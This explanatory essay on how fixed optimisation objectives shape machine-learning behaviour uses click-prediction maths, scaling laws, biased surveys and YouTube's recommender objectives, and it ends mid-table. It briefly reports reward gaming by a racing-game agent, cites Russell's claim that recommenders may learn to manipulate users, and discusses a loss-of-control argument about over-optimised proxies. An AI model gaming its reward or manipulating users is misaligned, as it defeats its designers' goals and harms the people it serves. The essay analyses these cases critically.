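# How fixed optimisation objectives shape learned behaviour as training data grows

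## Objectives, losses and training data

Machine-learning systems learn most of their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Before training, the designers choose an objective, a numerical criterion that the training procedure uses to compare versions of the system. A company that sells advertising might choose the accuracy of click predictions, and a maker of photo software might choose agreement with labels from human annotators. Training then adjusts the system, example by example, to improve its score. Designers choose these criteria partly because they can measure them, so a system can score well and still disappoint the people who built it. Adding data usually brings the system closer to the best score it can reach, but does not change the objective.

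### Models, losses and averages

Here, a model is a formula that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the numbers that can be adjusted. For example, a click predictor takes a description of a viewer and a video and outputs the probability that the viewer will click. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes training as gradually adjusting the parameters to lower an objective function, which is large when the model does badly and small when it does well.

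The loss is the value of that expression on an example. For systems that take a sequence of actions, designers usually use a reward instead, which training increases. This changes little mathematically, because minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment with a boat in a racing video game, where the reward was points. The boat learned to circle endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

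A choice of loss that looks technical can change what a model learns. Suppose no viewer is more than 40% likely to click on any video. If the loss counts wrong yes-or-no guesses, the best model always answers "no click", so it can't rank videos. A loss that penalises inaccurate probabilities instead requires the best model to distinguish a video with a 3% chance of a click from one with a 30% chance.

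The examples come from the training distribution, which also determines how often each kind of case turns up. For a video site, it might consist of the occasions when the site showed a viewer a video. If nine in ten of those occasions happened on phones, phones get about nine tenths of the weight in the average loss, and a mistake that affects only television screens raises that average very little.

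Write $x_i$ for the input in example $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome, $w$ for the parameters and $\ell$ for the loss. The average training loss over $n$ examples is

$$\hat{L}_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

The population loss is the average that the same model would get on unlimited data from the training distribution $D$:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(w; x, y)].$$

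Engineers can compute the average training loss directly, but they can only estimate the population loss, typically on examples held out of training. Fox (2014), in lecture slides on this kind of training, writes the expected loss as an integral, $\int p(x)\,\ell(w,x)\,dx$, in which each kind of case counts in proportion to its probability. The population loss therefore depends on the distribution of cases, and a model with unchanged parameters can have a different population loss next year because the viewers have changed. Neither formula includes what the site's owners hope viewers will get out of watching.

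### One training step

Click prediction is a big business in its own right. McMahan, Holt and colleagues, in *Ad Click Prediction*, describe lessons from a deployed Google system and call the task central to a multi-billion dollar industry. A simple model for the job is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the case by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In the notation of Stratos (2018), in *On Logistic Regression*, the predicted probability is

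$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot x)}.$$

The usual loss is the log loss, with $y = 1$ for a click and $y = 0$ for none:

$$\ell = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Here is one step with invented numbers. The model has three features: a constant that always equals 1, a feature that equals 1 if the viewer watched a cooking video this week, and a feature that equals 1 if the thumbnail shows a face. Their current weights are −2.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The viewer watched a cooking video and the thumbnail shows no face, so the weighted sum is −1.5 and the predicted probability of a click is 0.182.

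The viewer clicks, so the loss is $-\log 0.182$, about 1.70. Without a click it would have been about 0.20, because the model gave a click a low probability. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *47 practical experiences for ad click prediction* (2019) gives the gradient for this model as $(p - y)x$ in its notes on the method. That comes to −0.818 for each feature that was present and zero for the absent face. Training moves the weights against the gradient by a small fraction of it, say a tenth, so the constant's weight goes from −2.0 to −1.918, the cooking weight goes from 0.5 to 0.582, and the face weight doesn't change. For the same case, the model now predicts 0.208, with a loss of 1.57.

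If the viewer had scrolled past, the same two weights would have fallen by 0.018 each. A click therefore moves the weights about four and a half times as far as a non-click, and if viewers in this situation click 18.2% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel on average. Fox describes the one-example gradient as an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the true gradient, meaning that it points the right way on average but can be badly wrong for any single example.

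The record of the event is $y = 1$, whether the viewer loved the video or closed it after four seconds.

### Goal, objective, behaviour, use

Complaints that an algorithm "wants" clicks tend to conflate several things, and Rudner and Toner distinguish three of them using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, which is that the mug arrives promptly and nothing breaks. The design specification is the expression the designer writes, perhaps one that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

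For a robot that may be enough. A predictive model only puts out a number, though, and somebody else decides what happens next, so it helps to split the observed behaviour in two. For a video site the result looks like this:

- The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone wrote it into the objective. This site wants satisfied viewers.
- The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, here the log loss on clicks. Clicks serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for satisfaction.
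- The behaviour learned is whatever the trained parameters compute: an estimate of how likely this viewer is to click on this video.
- The use made of the output is a sorting rule. The site puts the video with the highest estimate at the top of the page. An engineer wrote that rule, and no training example had any part in it.

In another invented example, the model predicts the click rates of two videos exactly. One video has a thumbnail advertising a scandal that the video never covers. Of every 100 people who see it, 18 click and 4 are glad they did. The other is a plain tutorial on fixing a tap, which 12 click and 9 are glad they did. The site ranks by predicted clicks, so the scandal video comes first, and another billion click records would not change that because the predictions are already correct. The owners could keep the model and change the ranking, for example by multiplying each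 click probability by an estimate of the fraction of clickers who end up glad, which would put the tutorial ahead by 9 to 4. They would need data on gladness, which the click log does not contain. They could also use the same model to forecast server load, where it doesn't matter whether people enjoy what they click.

A site with few examples has a different trouble, because its model may predict even clicks badly. More data can help there.

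Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that fits the same pattern. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but its engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, so the objective amounted to resemblance to past hires. The model learned to give lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the engineers noticed only after several months. The harm to applicants depends largely on how much anyone used the ratings, which is unclear. The model's behaviour was consistent with its objective, because imitating a skewed hiring record scores well on resemblance to that record. Training on more résumés from the same record would presumably have made the model imitate it more closely.

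The intended goal is the hardest of the four to define. In discussing social media, Rudner and Toner suppose that the ideal specification would be to maximise user engagement without radicalising some of the users. That is more a company's goal than a viewer's. If a site's owners care mainly about revenue, ranking by clicks may serve their goal well and their viewers badly. The conflict is then between the owners' and viewers' interests, not between the owners' goal and the formula. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter on AI and human values, observes that most technical discussion of the problem assumes one person and one machine. A video site has viewers, uploaders, advertisers and shareholders, and "what the designers want" may be a compromise that none of these groups would accept.

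### What "fixed" means

An objective is fixed when the formula for scoring predictions does not change as training examples arrive. The model's parameters change at every step, its behaviour eventually changes too, and the mix of examples can drift. For example, a loss based on clicks does not become a measure of satisfaction as click data accumulates. Engineers can replace the objective, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time, but they make that decision outside the training process, and the new objective then stays fixed as well.

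A machine can adapt a great deal under a fixed criterion. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes draughts (checkers) programs whose standard was always winning, but which periodically reweighted factors such as pieces gained or mobility, using the weighting that corresponded best to games won as opposed to lost or drawn. Tricks that had beaten the machine earlier might stop working, and after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training it could play markedly better than its programmer.

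### Wiener's warning and Russell's criticism

In draughts, the score matches what people want, which is to win. Wiener worried about cases where the two differ. He argued that a machine that learned to fight a war from a war game might find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival, if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country really wished for. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In his best-known sentence, Wiener therefore warned that we had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers often shorten this sentence, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* does, and leave out that it concerns machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the data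 to step in before the action is complete. Wiener cared as much about whether operators have the information to intervene as about whether they have the power. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. Similarly, the owners of a video site can switch off the ranking whenever they like, but if they look only at clicks, they may see no reason to.

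Arthur Samuel, who had published on machine learning in draughts the year before, rejected this. In his reply of September 1960, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". That seems right as a description of the click model, but it is a weaker rebuttal than Samuel thought, because the trouble in the bottle factory comes from the unforeseen consequences of an instruction that a person gave. Two decades later, in comments for a fellow academic, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Yet he endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that the dangers of machines are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen objective would seem to be one of those shortcomings.

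In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticises the whole field of AI for building machines that optimise a fixed, known objective defined by people. He calls this practice the "standard model" and finds it in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics too. He grants that it has been increasingly successful but still considers it a mistake. He argues that AI took a sensible definition of human intelligence, acting to achieve one's own objectives, and applied it to machines, whose objectives people have to write down. People can do this completely for a puzzle or a board game, but are very unlikely to manage it outside such settings, and the more capable the machine, the more damage an omission can do. Like Samuel, Russell holds that the objectives come from people and that a machine need not develop a will of its own, but he does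 not find this reassuring. He proposes machines that stay uncertain about the objective and learn about it from human behaviour.

Russell's favourite present-day example deserves some caution. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes that content-selection algorithms on social media, which typically maximise clickthrough or something close to it, will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He cites a 2019 Wired article that he co-wrote, and says only that the effect "may be" contributing to polarisation. The claim also depends on the objective. A system whose reward adds up clicks over months can gain by changing its users. The logistic model in the worked example has a loss that covers one viewer, one video and one click, so making that viewer more predictable next month does not lower it. A site that ranks by such a model may still change its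 audience over time, but the cause would have to be the ranking and the data it produces.

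## What more data changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose the video site keeps its log loss and logistic model but collects a hundred times as many click records. Some of the model's errors will shrink, and others will stay the same size. For simple models, an engineer can work out in advance which errors will shrink.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare a trained model with $f^*$, the function with the lowest population loss of any function at all. Even $f^*$ has some loss, because nobody can be certain whether a given viewer will click. Between the two they place a pair of intermediate models. The best-scoring model, $f_F$, has the lowest population loss among the models that the system can represent, and $f_n$ has the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples. If $\tilde f_n$ is the model that the training run actually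 delivers, its shortfall splits as

$$L(\tilde f_n) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(f_F) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(f_n) - L(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde f_n) - L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

In a small example with invented numbers, half of the site's viewers have watched a cooking video this week, half of the thumbnails show a face, and the four combinations are equally common. Cooking viewers click 30% of the time when the thumbnail shows a face and 10% when it doesn't. For everyone else, the rates are reversed. The logistic model has one weight for cooking and one for faces and adds them together, so it can't represent an effect of faces that is positive for one audience and negative for the other. Its best weights predict a 20% click rate for all four combinations.

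That gives a population loss of 0.500, compared with 0.468 for a model with the four true rates. The approximation error is therefore 0.032, even with a billion records. An engineer could remove it by adding a feature that equals 1 only when a cooking viewer sees a face.

Estimation error arises because the training records are only a sample. For a model with three weights (cooking, faces and the constant) trained on $n$ records, it averages about $3/(2n)$ by the standard large-sample approximation. That is 0.0015 with a thousand records and 0.0000015 with a million. Even at a thousand records, estimation error is only about a twentieth of the approximation error, so more data reduces only the smaller of the two.

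Optimisation error is the error left when training stops before it reaches the lowest possible training loss. Bottou and Bousquet see little reason to eliminate it, since the training loss only approximates the population loss. They say that more examples usually lower the estimation error and raise the computing time, and that a larger family of models usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error.

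Data can still affect the other terms indirectly. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes that a larger dataset will probably increase the computation needed to reach the same optimisation error. If computing time is the limit, engineers may do better by processing more examples less thoroughly. Bottou and Bousquet compared four training methods and found that the ones that update on a single random example at a time were the worst at minimising the training loss but the best on new examples for a given amount of computing. Their analysis covers models that are linear in their parameters, with convex losses, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy. Engineers with more data also tend to build bigger models, which lowers the approximation error, and this improvement may be wrongly attributed to the data.

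All three errors are differences between population losses on the same objective, so none of them measures the gap between that objective and the intended goal. In the earlier example of the scandal video and the tap tutorial, all three were zero, but the site still put the less satisfying video first.

### Means, medians and probabilities

As estimation error shrinks, the trained model approaches the best-scoring model, and the choice of loss determines which model that is. For example, suppose ten viewers watch a video for 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 30 minutes, and adding more viewers would not change these proportions. The site's operators want to predict one number for this video.

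With squared loss, the average loss of a prediction $q$ is the average of $(q-y)^2$. Its derivative is $2(q-4)$, so the best prediction is the mean, 4 minutes. With absolute loss, $|q-y|$, a small increase in $q$ raises the error for each viewer below $q$ and lowers it for each viewer above. The best prediction therefore has as many viewers below it as above. Anything from 0 to 1 minute does equally well, and by convention the median is the midpoint, 0.5. If the site trains with log loss on whether a viewer watches at all, the average loss for a predicted probability $p$ is $-0.5\log p - 0.5\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, the true share of viewers who watch.

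| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 78.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 minutes | 90.45 | 4.0 |

If every viewer watches a second video for 3 minutes, a site that ranks by the squared-loss prediction puts the first video on top, 4 against 3. Ranking by the median reverses the order (0.5 against 3), as does ranking by the probability (0.5 against 1). More data won't settle which order to use, because the three losses predict different quantities and all three predictions are correct. The squared-loss ranking also depends heavily on one person, who supplied 30 of the 40 minutes watched on the first video.

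In practice, it is easy to choose an error measure that rewards the wrong forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true conditional mean. A pessimist always said 0.05 and an optimist always said 5. The first forecaster won clearly on squared error, but the pessimist beat her on absolute error, by 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beat her on relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast. On absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual outcome, a smaller forecast always had a lower expected error in this simulation, so the best strategy was to forecast a value close to zero. In three of the four surveys of businesses that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents said they used absolute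 percentage error.

Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring function in advance or naming the quantity wanted and using a score that this quantity minimises. Many quantities have such a score. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, the best prediction is the 90th percentile, which for the ten viewers is anything from 6 to 30 minutes. For yes-or-no outcomes, squared loss and log loss both lead to the true probability, so different formulas can have the same limit. But some quantities do not minimise any loss on a single forecast. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, roughly the average outcome in the worst few percent of cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit how badly things go for the unluckiest users.

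### When the model class excludes the truth

The logistic model that predicts 20% for everybody is wrong in all four cases, but it still settles on a definite answer. The econometrician Halbert White explained why in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss. Statisticians had mostly studied it by assuming that some setting of the parameters was true. White dropped that assumption and showed that, under fairly mild conditions, the estimates still converge to the model in the class that is closest to the truth.

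Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If outcomes really follow the distribution $g$ and the model with parameters $w$ gives them the distribution $f_w$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_w) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\left[\log g(y) - \log f_w(y)\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The model's population log loss, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}[-\log f_w(y)]$, equals the entropy of $g$ plus the KL divergence. The entropy is the loss that remains even with perfect probabilities. The parameters don't affect it, so lowering the log loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the cooking example, the entropy is 0.468 and the divergence is 0.032.

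Even the closest model in a class may be far from the true distribution. Suppose an engineer models the viewing times with a normal distribution (a bell curve). The closest one has a mean of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of about 8.8 minutes, which implies that about a third of viewings last less than zero minutes. A larger sample would only make the estimate of that impossible proportion more precise. The model gets the mean right, so it might be adequate for forecasting total viewing time but useless for estimating how many people leave immediately.

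White's result requires, among other conditions, that examples be drawn independently from one distribution and that a single member of the model class be closest to that distribution. Neural networks generally fail the second condition because many settings of the weights compute the same function, so for them the result is better read as a claim about predictions than about weights. It also holds only if training finds the minimum.

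### Data scaling laws

For large neural networks nobody can calculate the estimation error as neatly as $3/(2n)$, so engineers train many models and fit a curve to the results. The usual form for data is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\,b}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $E$, $B$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The best-known constants come from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) with log loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published them in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, based on more than 400 training runs. Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data points from one of the published charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, for a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, is

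$$L(N, D) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the first two terms add up to 1.899. With 100 billion tokens of training data, the last term is 0.197, for a loss of 2.096. With a trillion tokens, it is 0.085, for a loss of 1.984. The tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.112, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.048. These figures extrapolate beyond the largest models in the original runs. The constants also depend on the text, how the software divides it into tokens, and the network design, so developers refit them for their own systems, and 1.984 does not predict the loss of any 2026 model.

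The floor $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. In the formula for a fixed model of 70 billion parameters, the floor is 1.899. The constant 1.8172 estimates how unpredictable the text is even for an ideal predictor, and the other 0.081 corresponds roughly to approximation error, which a bigger model could reduce. No training run reaches the floor, so its value comes from extending a curve, and the two groups got quite different values for the constant, 1.69 and 1.82, from essentially the same experiments.

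Theory gives some reason to expect such slow curves. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for networks that learn an unknown function of $d$ inputs from $n$ noisy examples. In the classical case, with a network sized to suit the data, the expected squared error falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is. With $\beta = 1$, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data for one input and 64 times as much for ten. These results don't predict the exponent for a particular language model, because real problems often have structure that makes learning easier, and most such analyses assume that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss.

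A scaling curve plots the objective on its vertical axis, so it doesn't show how well a model meets its designers' intended goal. If nine out of ten sentences in the training text that begin "We only use ten per cent of" go on to repeat the myth about the brain, a model at the loss floor $E$ gives the myth a probability of 90%. If its designers wanted accurate statements about neuroscience, a rise from perhaps 80% to 90% over the last stretch of the curve would lower the loss but take the model further from their goal. A lower floor doesn't mean better text either. Engineers could lower $E$ by training on a corpus of form letters, which are easy to predict.

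### A quarter of a million answers a week

We have so far taken the training distribution as given. But the population loss is an average over that distribution, so whoever decides how to collect the data also decides what counts as a good score. Surveys are a clear example because an average is one of the simplest things to learn from data, and the true value is occasionally known.

In the first half of 2021, several surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the surveys' estimates with the doses counted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention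 (CDC). By May the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse 14 points too high, and their margins of error were far too small to cover the gap. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people at a time was about 4 points off in mid-May, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues analyse the error with an exact formula. For a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ respond,

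$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \hat\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

The left side is the survey average minus the true average, $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and $\hat\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they end up in the data. Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. In a hypothetical country of 250 million adults, half are vaccinated, and 116 of every 100,000 vaccinated adults respond to a survey, compared with 84 of every 100,000 unvaccinated adults. The survey gets 250,000 responses, and the correlation is only 0.005. But the survey's estimate of the vaccination rate is 58%, which is 8 points too high, about the error expected from a random sample of 40 people.

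If the organisers send out ten times as many invitations and the response rates stay in proportion, the survey's estimate is still 58%, with a margin of error a third as wide. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the real Facebook survey in April 2021 was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Giving more weight to underrepresented groups may not remove the error. The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany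 differed significantly from the vaccination benchmark for adults under 60, and 24 of those were too high. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, against 14% for one with 2,700. Accuracy seems to depend on how the organisers recruit people.

The Facebook survey's operators replied to an earlier version of the criticism in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places, not to measure a national rate. On 27 March, one of the survey's worst dates, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately, and by summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. This is a fair point, and Bradley and colleagues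 also found that the state rankings were much better in May than in March. The defence is weaker for changes over time. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the survey's estimates in each state rose in step with the official ones, but they use a rank correlation, which is a lenient test for a total that can only go up. The survey got the size of the rise wrong, since its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. More rows therefore help with ranking the states far more than with measuring the rate.

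A trained model has the same weakness, and it may not show up in the loss. If the site's records in the cooking example contain no cases in which other viewers saw a thumbnail without a face, the logistic model can fit the three remaining click rates perfectly, so with unlimited data its shortfall on the training distribution is zero. For the missing case it predicts a click rate of 2.8%, while the true rate is 30%, and the log loss on its own would never reveal the error. The objective is in effect the loss together with the sampling, so a site whose ranking decides which cases reach its records is partly setting the objective.

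### The objective satisfaction assumption

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the split into three errors to challenge the "objective satisfaction assumption", their name for the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective. Formally, the trained model must have the lowest population loss of all possible functions. They argue that the assumption is almost certainly false for any real system, because networks, datasets and computing budgets are finite. A general-purpose AI system's behaviour will therefore differ from its developers' intentions both because the model doesn't fully satisfy its objective and because the objective is an imperfect version of what they want. They say that under strong enough optimisation this could end in an irreversible loss of control, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

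The opening claim is right, but its proof has a flaw. Maier and colleagues measure all three errors on the population loss and state that none can be negative, so any non-zero error refutes the assumption. But optimisation error can be negative when measured this way. Suppose viewers click on a video 18.2% of the time, but the first ten viewers happen not to, which has a probability of about 13%. If the software allows no prediction below 0.1%, the model with the lowest training loss predicts 0.1%, and its population loss is 1.26. A run that stops early, at a prediction of 5%, has a population loss of 0.59. Stopping early improved the model, so the optimisation error is −0.67. Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring optimisation error on the training loss, where it cannot be negative. This repair would change little in Maier and colleagues' argument, because the total shortfall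 is never negative and the three errors would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

A bigger difficulty is that the claim implies little even if one accepts it. The assumption is so strict that a click model with an error in the sixth decimal place violates it. An image classifier that gives the right label a probability of 98% where 99% would be correct has failed to minimise its log loss, but it may still label every picture correctly. Maier and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from such failures that a classifier must misclassify some images. In practice, the size of the shortfall and the cases it affects both matter, because a low average can hide large errors on rare cases, such as the site's television viewers.

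Their treatment of estimation error is more useful. They observe that a finite dataset changes the objective, because training minimises the loss on the data that exist, whereas limited capacity and limited computing leave it unchanged. They count bias in the data as part of estimation error, along with the error due to limited size. More records from the same source reduce the error due to chance but not the bias, as the vaccination surveys show. The gap between the data and the world also produces shortcuts, as when a vision model learns to associate insects with foliage.

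The argument that these gaps lead to disaster relies on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Maier and colleagues consider the discrepancy between a proxy and the true goal across many possible models, and select models with higher and higher proxy scores. If extreme values of the discrepancy are rarer than extreme values of the goal, selection keeps helping. If they are more common, selection stops helping and can eventually make things worse, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover particular families of distributions, and that nobody can measure how common extreme discrepancies are without being able to write down the true goal. They still call the harmful case a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems, arguing that human preferences have many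 dimensions that a proxy leaves out. Those missing dimensions are a reason for concern, but not knowing which case applies is weak evidence that the harmful one does.

It is also a different process from adding data to a fixed model. As click records accumulate, the click model approaches one set of predictions and stays there. The site that ranks by those predictions still puts the scandal video first, which is a poor result, but the ranking does not keep getting worse as more records are added. A system that searches widely for high-scoring actions might do worse. Experiments on models trained against a learned measure of human approval are more directly relevant to that possibility than the three-error split is.

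Maier and colleagues suggest imposing their limit by stopping training early, which deliberately leaves some optimisation error, or by restricting what the model can represent, which deliberately leaves some approximation error. If the objective is a bad enough proxy, they would prefer a model that satisfies it less well. In the scandal video example, a cruder click model could even help by accident. If it rated both videos at 15%, it would put the tap tutorial first about half the time.

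## Recommendation: ranking by clicks, watch time or stated preference

So far the video site has ranked two videos with one model. A large platform has millions of items, several models, and hand-written rules that turn the models' predictions into a page. Engineers choose an objective at more than one of these stages, and some platforms have changed their objectives several times.

### How a recommender builds a page

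A recommender system picks items for each user from a collection too large to browse. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) estimates that a platform like X, formerly Twitter, gets about 400 million new posts a day, while each user reads a few hundred. A computer can't directly use a goal such as keeping people entertained to choose which post to show someone now, so platforms rank posts by proxies they can predict for each one.

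*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a two-stage system. The candidate stage cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, a summary with long extracts, a neural network turns a viewer's watch history, searches, location and demographic details into a list of numbers. Each video also has a learned list of numbers, and the system picks the videos whose lists best match the viewer's. Engineers train this stage to predict which video a viewer will watch next. The ranking stage then scores each candidate using hundreds of features of the video and of the viewer's past interactions with it and similar videos, and the site shows those with the highest scores.

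Each stage has its own objective, so changing the ranking objective doesn't change which videos reach the ranking stage. If people with similar histories rarely watch tap tutorials, the tutorial may never get there, even if it would score well. Some of the system's behaviour comes from neither objective. A model trained on past viewing tends to favour older videos, so YouTube's engineers gave it the age of each training example as a feature, then set the age to zero when making recommendations.

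Many ranking stages predict several actions at once. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, among them replying, reposting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok, according to press reports from December 2021, predicted how long someone would watch and whether they would like or comment. A platform with several predictions has to combine them, typically as a weighted sum:

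$$\text{score} = \sum_k v_k\, p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight the platform gives that action. More records can make every $p_k$ more accurate, but someone at the company chooses the $v_k$, perhaps after testing several settings on live users.

### YouTube's move to watch time

In 2012, YouTube announced a change of objective in a post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company had built its search and suggestion features to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails", whether or not anyone stayed to watch. From then on, YouTube would favour suggestions that increased the time a viewer spent watching the next video and the ones after it.

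YouTube reported that viewers clicked less and watched more, with total viewing time rising as soon as the change took effect. It said that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". That may well have been true of many viewers, since someone who abandons a misleading video after four seconds probably didn't enjoy it. But the post's evidence was the rise in watch time, which the new system was built to increase, and YouTube offered no separate measure of happiness.

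Uploaders had been adjusting to the objective too. Some shortened their videos so viewers would watch a larger fraction, and others lengthened theirs to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because the company was considering what a video added to the whole viewing session.

### Weighted logistic regression

A click model can predict watch time with little change. Covington, Adams and Sargin kept the logistic regression and the log loss, but weighted each clicked example by the minutes watched. Examples without a click kept a weight of 1.

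To see what this does, take a video that viewers click with probability $p$ and then watch for $T$ minutes on average. If the model outputs $q$, its average weighted loss is

$$-\,pT \log q \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which requires $pT/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$. Rearranged, this gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{pT}{1-p}.$$

The left side is the odds for the model's output. On the right, $pT$ is the expected watch time per showing of the video, counting people who don't click as zero. If clicks are rare, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. For a video with a 2% click rate and 5 minutes per click, the expected watch time is 0.1 minutes and the odds are 0.102. The site therefore skips the squashing function when it makes recommendations and uses the odds, $\exp(w \cdot x)$, as its score.

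The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests the method on 100,000 simulated showings. At a click rate of 0.1%, the model's estimate matches the true average watch time of 0.058. At 50%, the model gives 12.61, while the true average is 6.28. This error follows from the formula above, because dividing by $1-p$ doubles the estimate when half of the viewers click.

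The error can also change the ranking. Suppose half of viewers click on one video and watch for 4 minutes, while a tenth click on another and watch for 30. The expected watch times are 2 minutes and 3 minutes, but the odds are 4 and 3.3, so the site would wrongly rank the first video higher. A model meant to replace ranking by clicks still gives some extra credit for them. Engineers can fix this by entering every showing once as a non-click with weight 1, and entering each click a second time as a click with weight equal to the minutes watched. The odds then equal $pT$ exactly.

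A related problem arises when engineers discard most non-clicks to save computing time, which leaves a training set where clicks are common. The blog post also simulates this, with a true click rate of 1% and a training set that is half clicks. With weights that correct for the discarded examples, the estimate is 0.609, against a true value of 0.602.

Even without these errors, the method estimates mean watch time, so one viewer who falls asleep with a video running may count for as much as a hundred people who watch a short one to the end.

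### Three videos, three orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective can matter. Viewers click on video A 10% of the time and watch for half a minute, and 5% of those who click are satisfied. Video B has a click rate of 4%, with 6 minutes per click and 30% satisfied. For video C the figures are 3%, 5 minutes and 90%. If the site shows each video 1,000 times, it can expect these totals:

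| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 240 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 150 | 27 |

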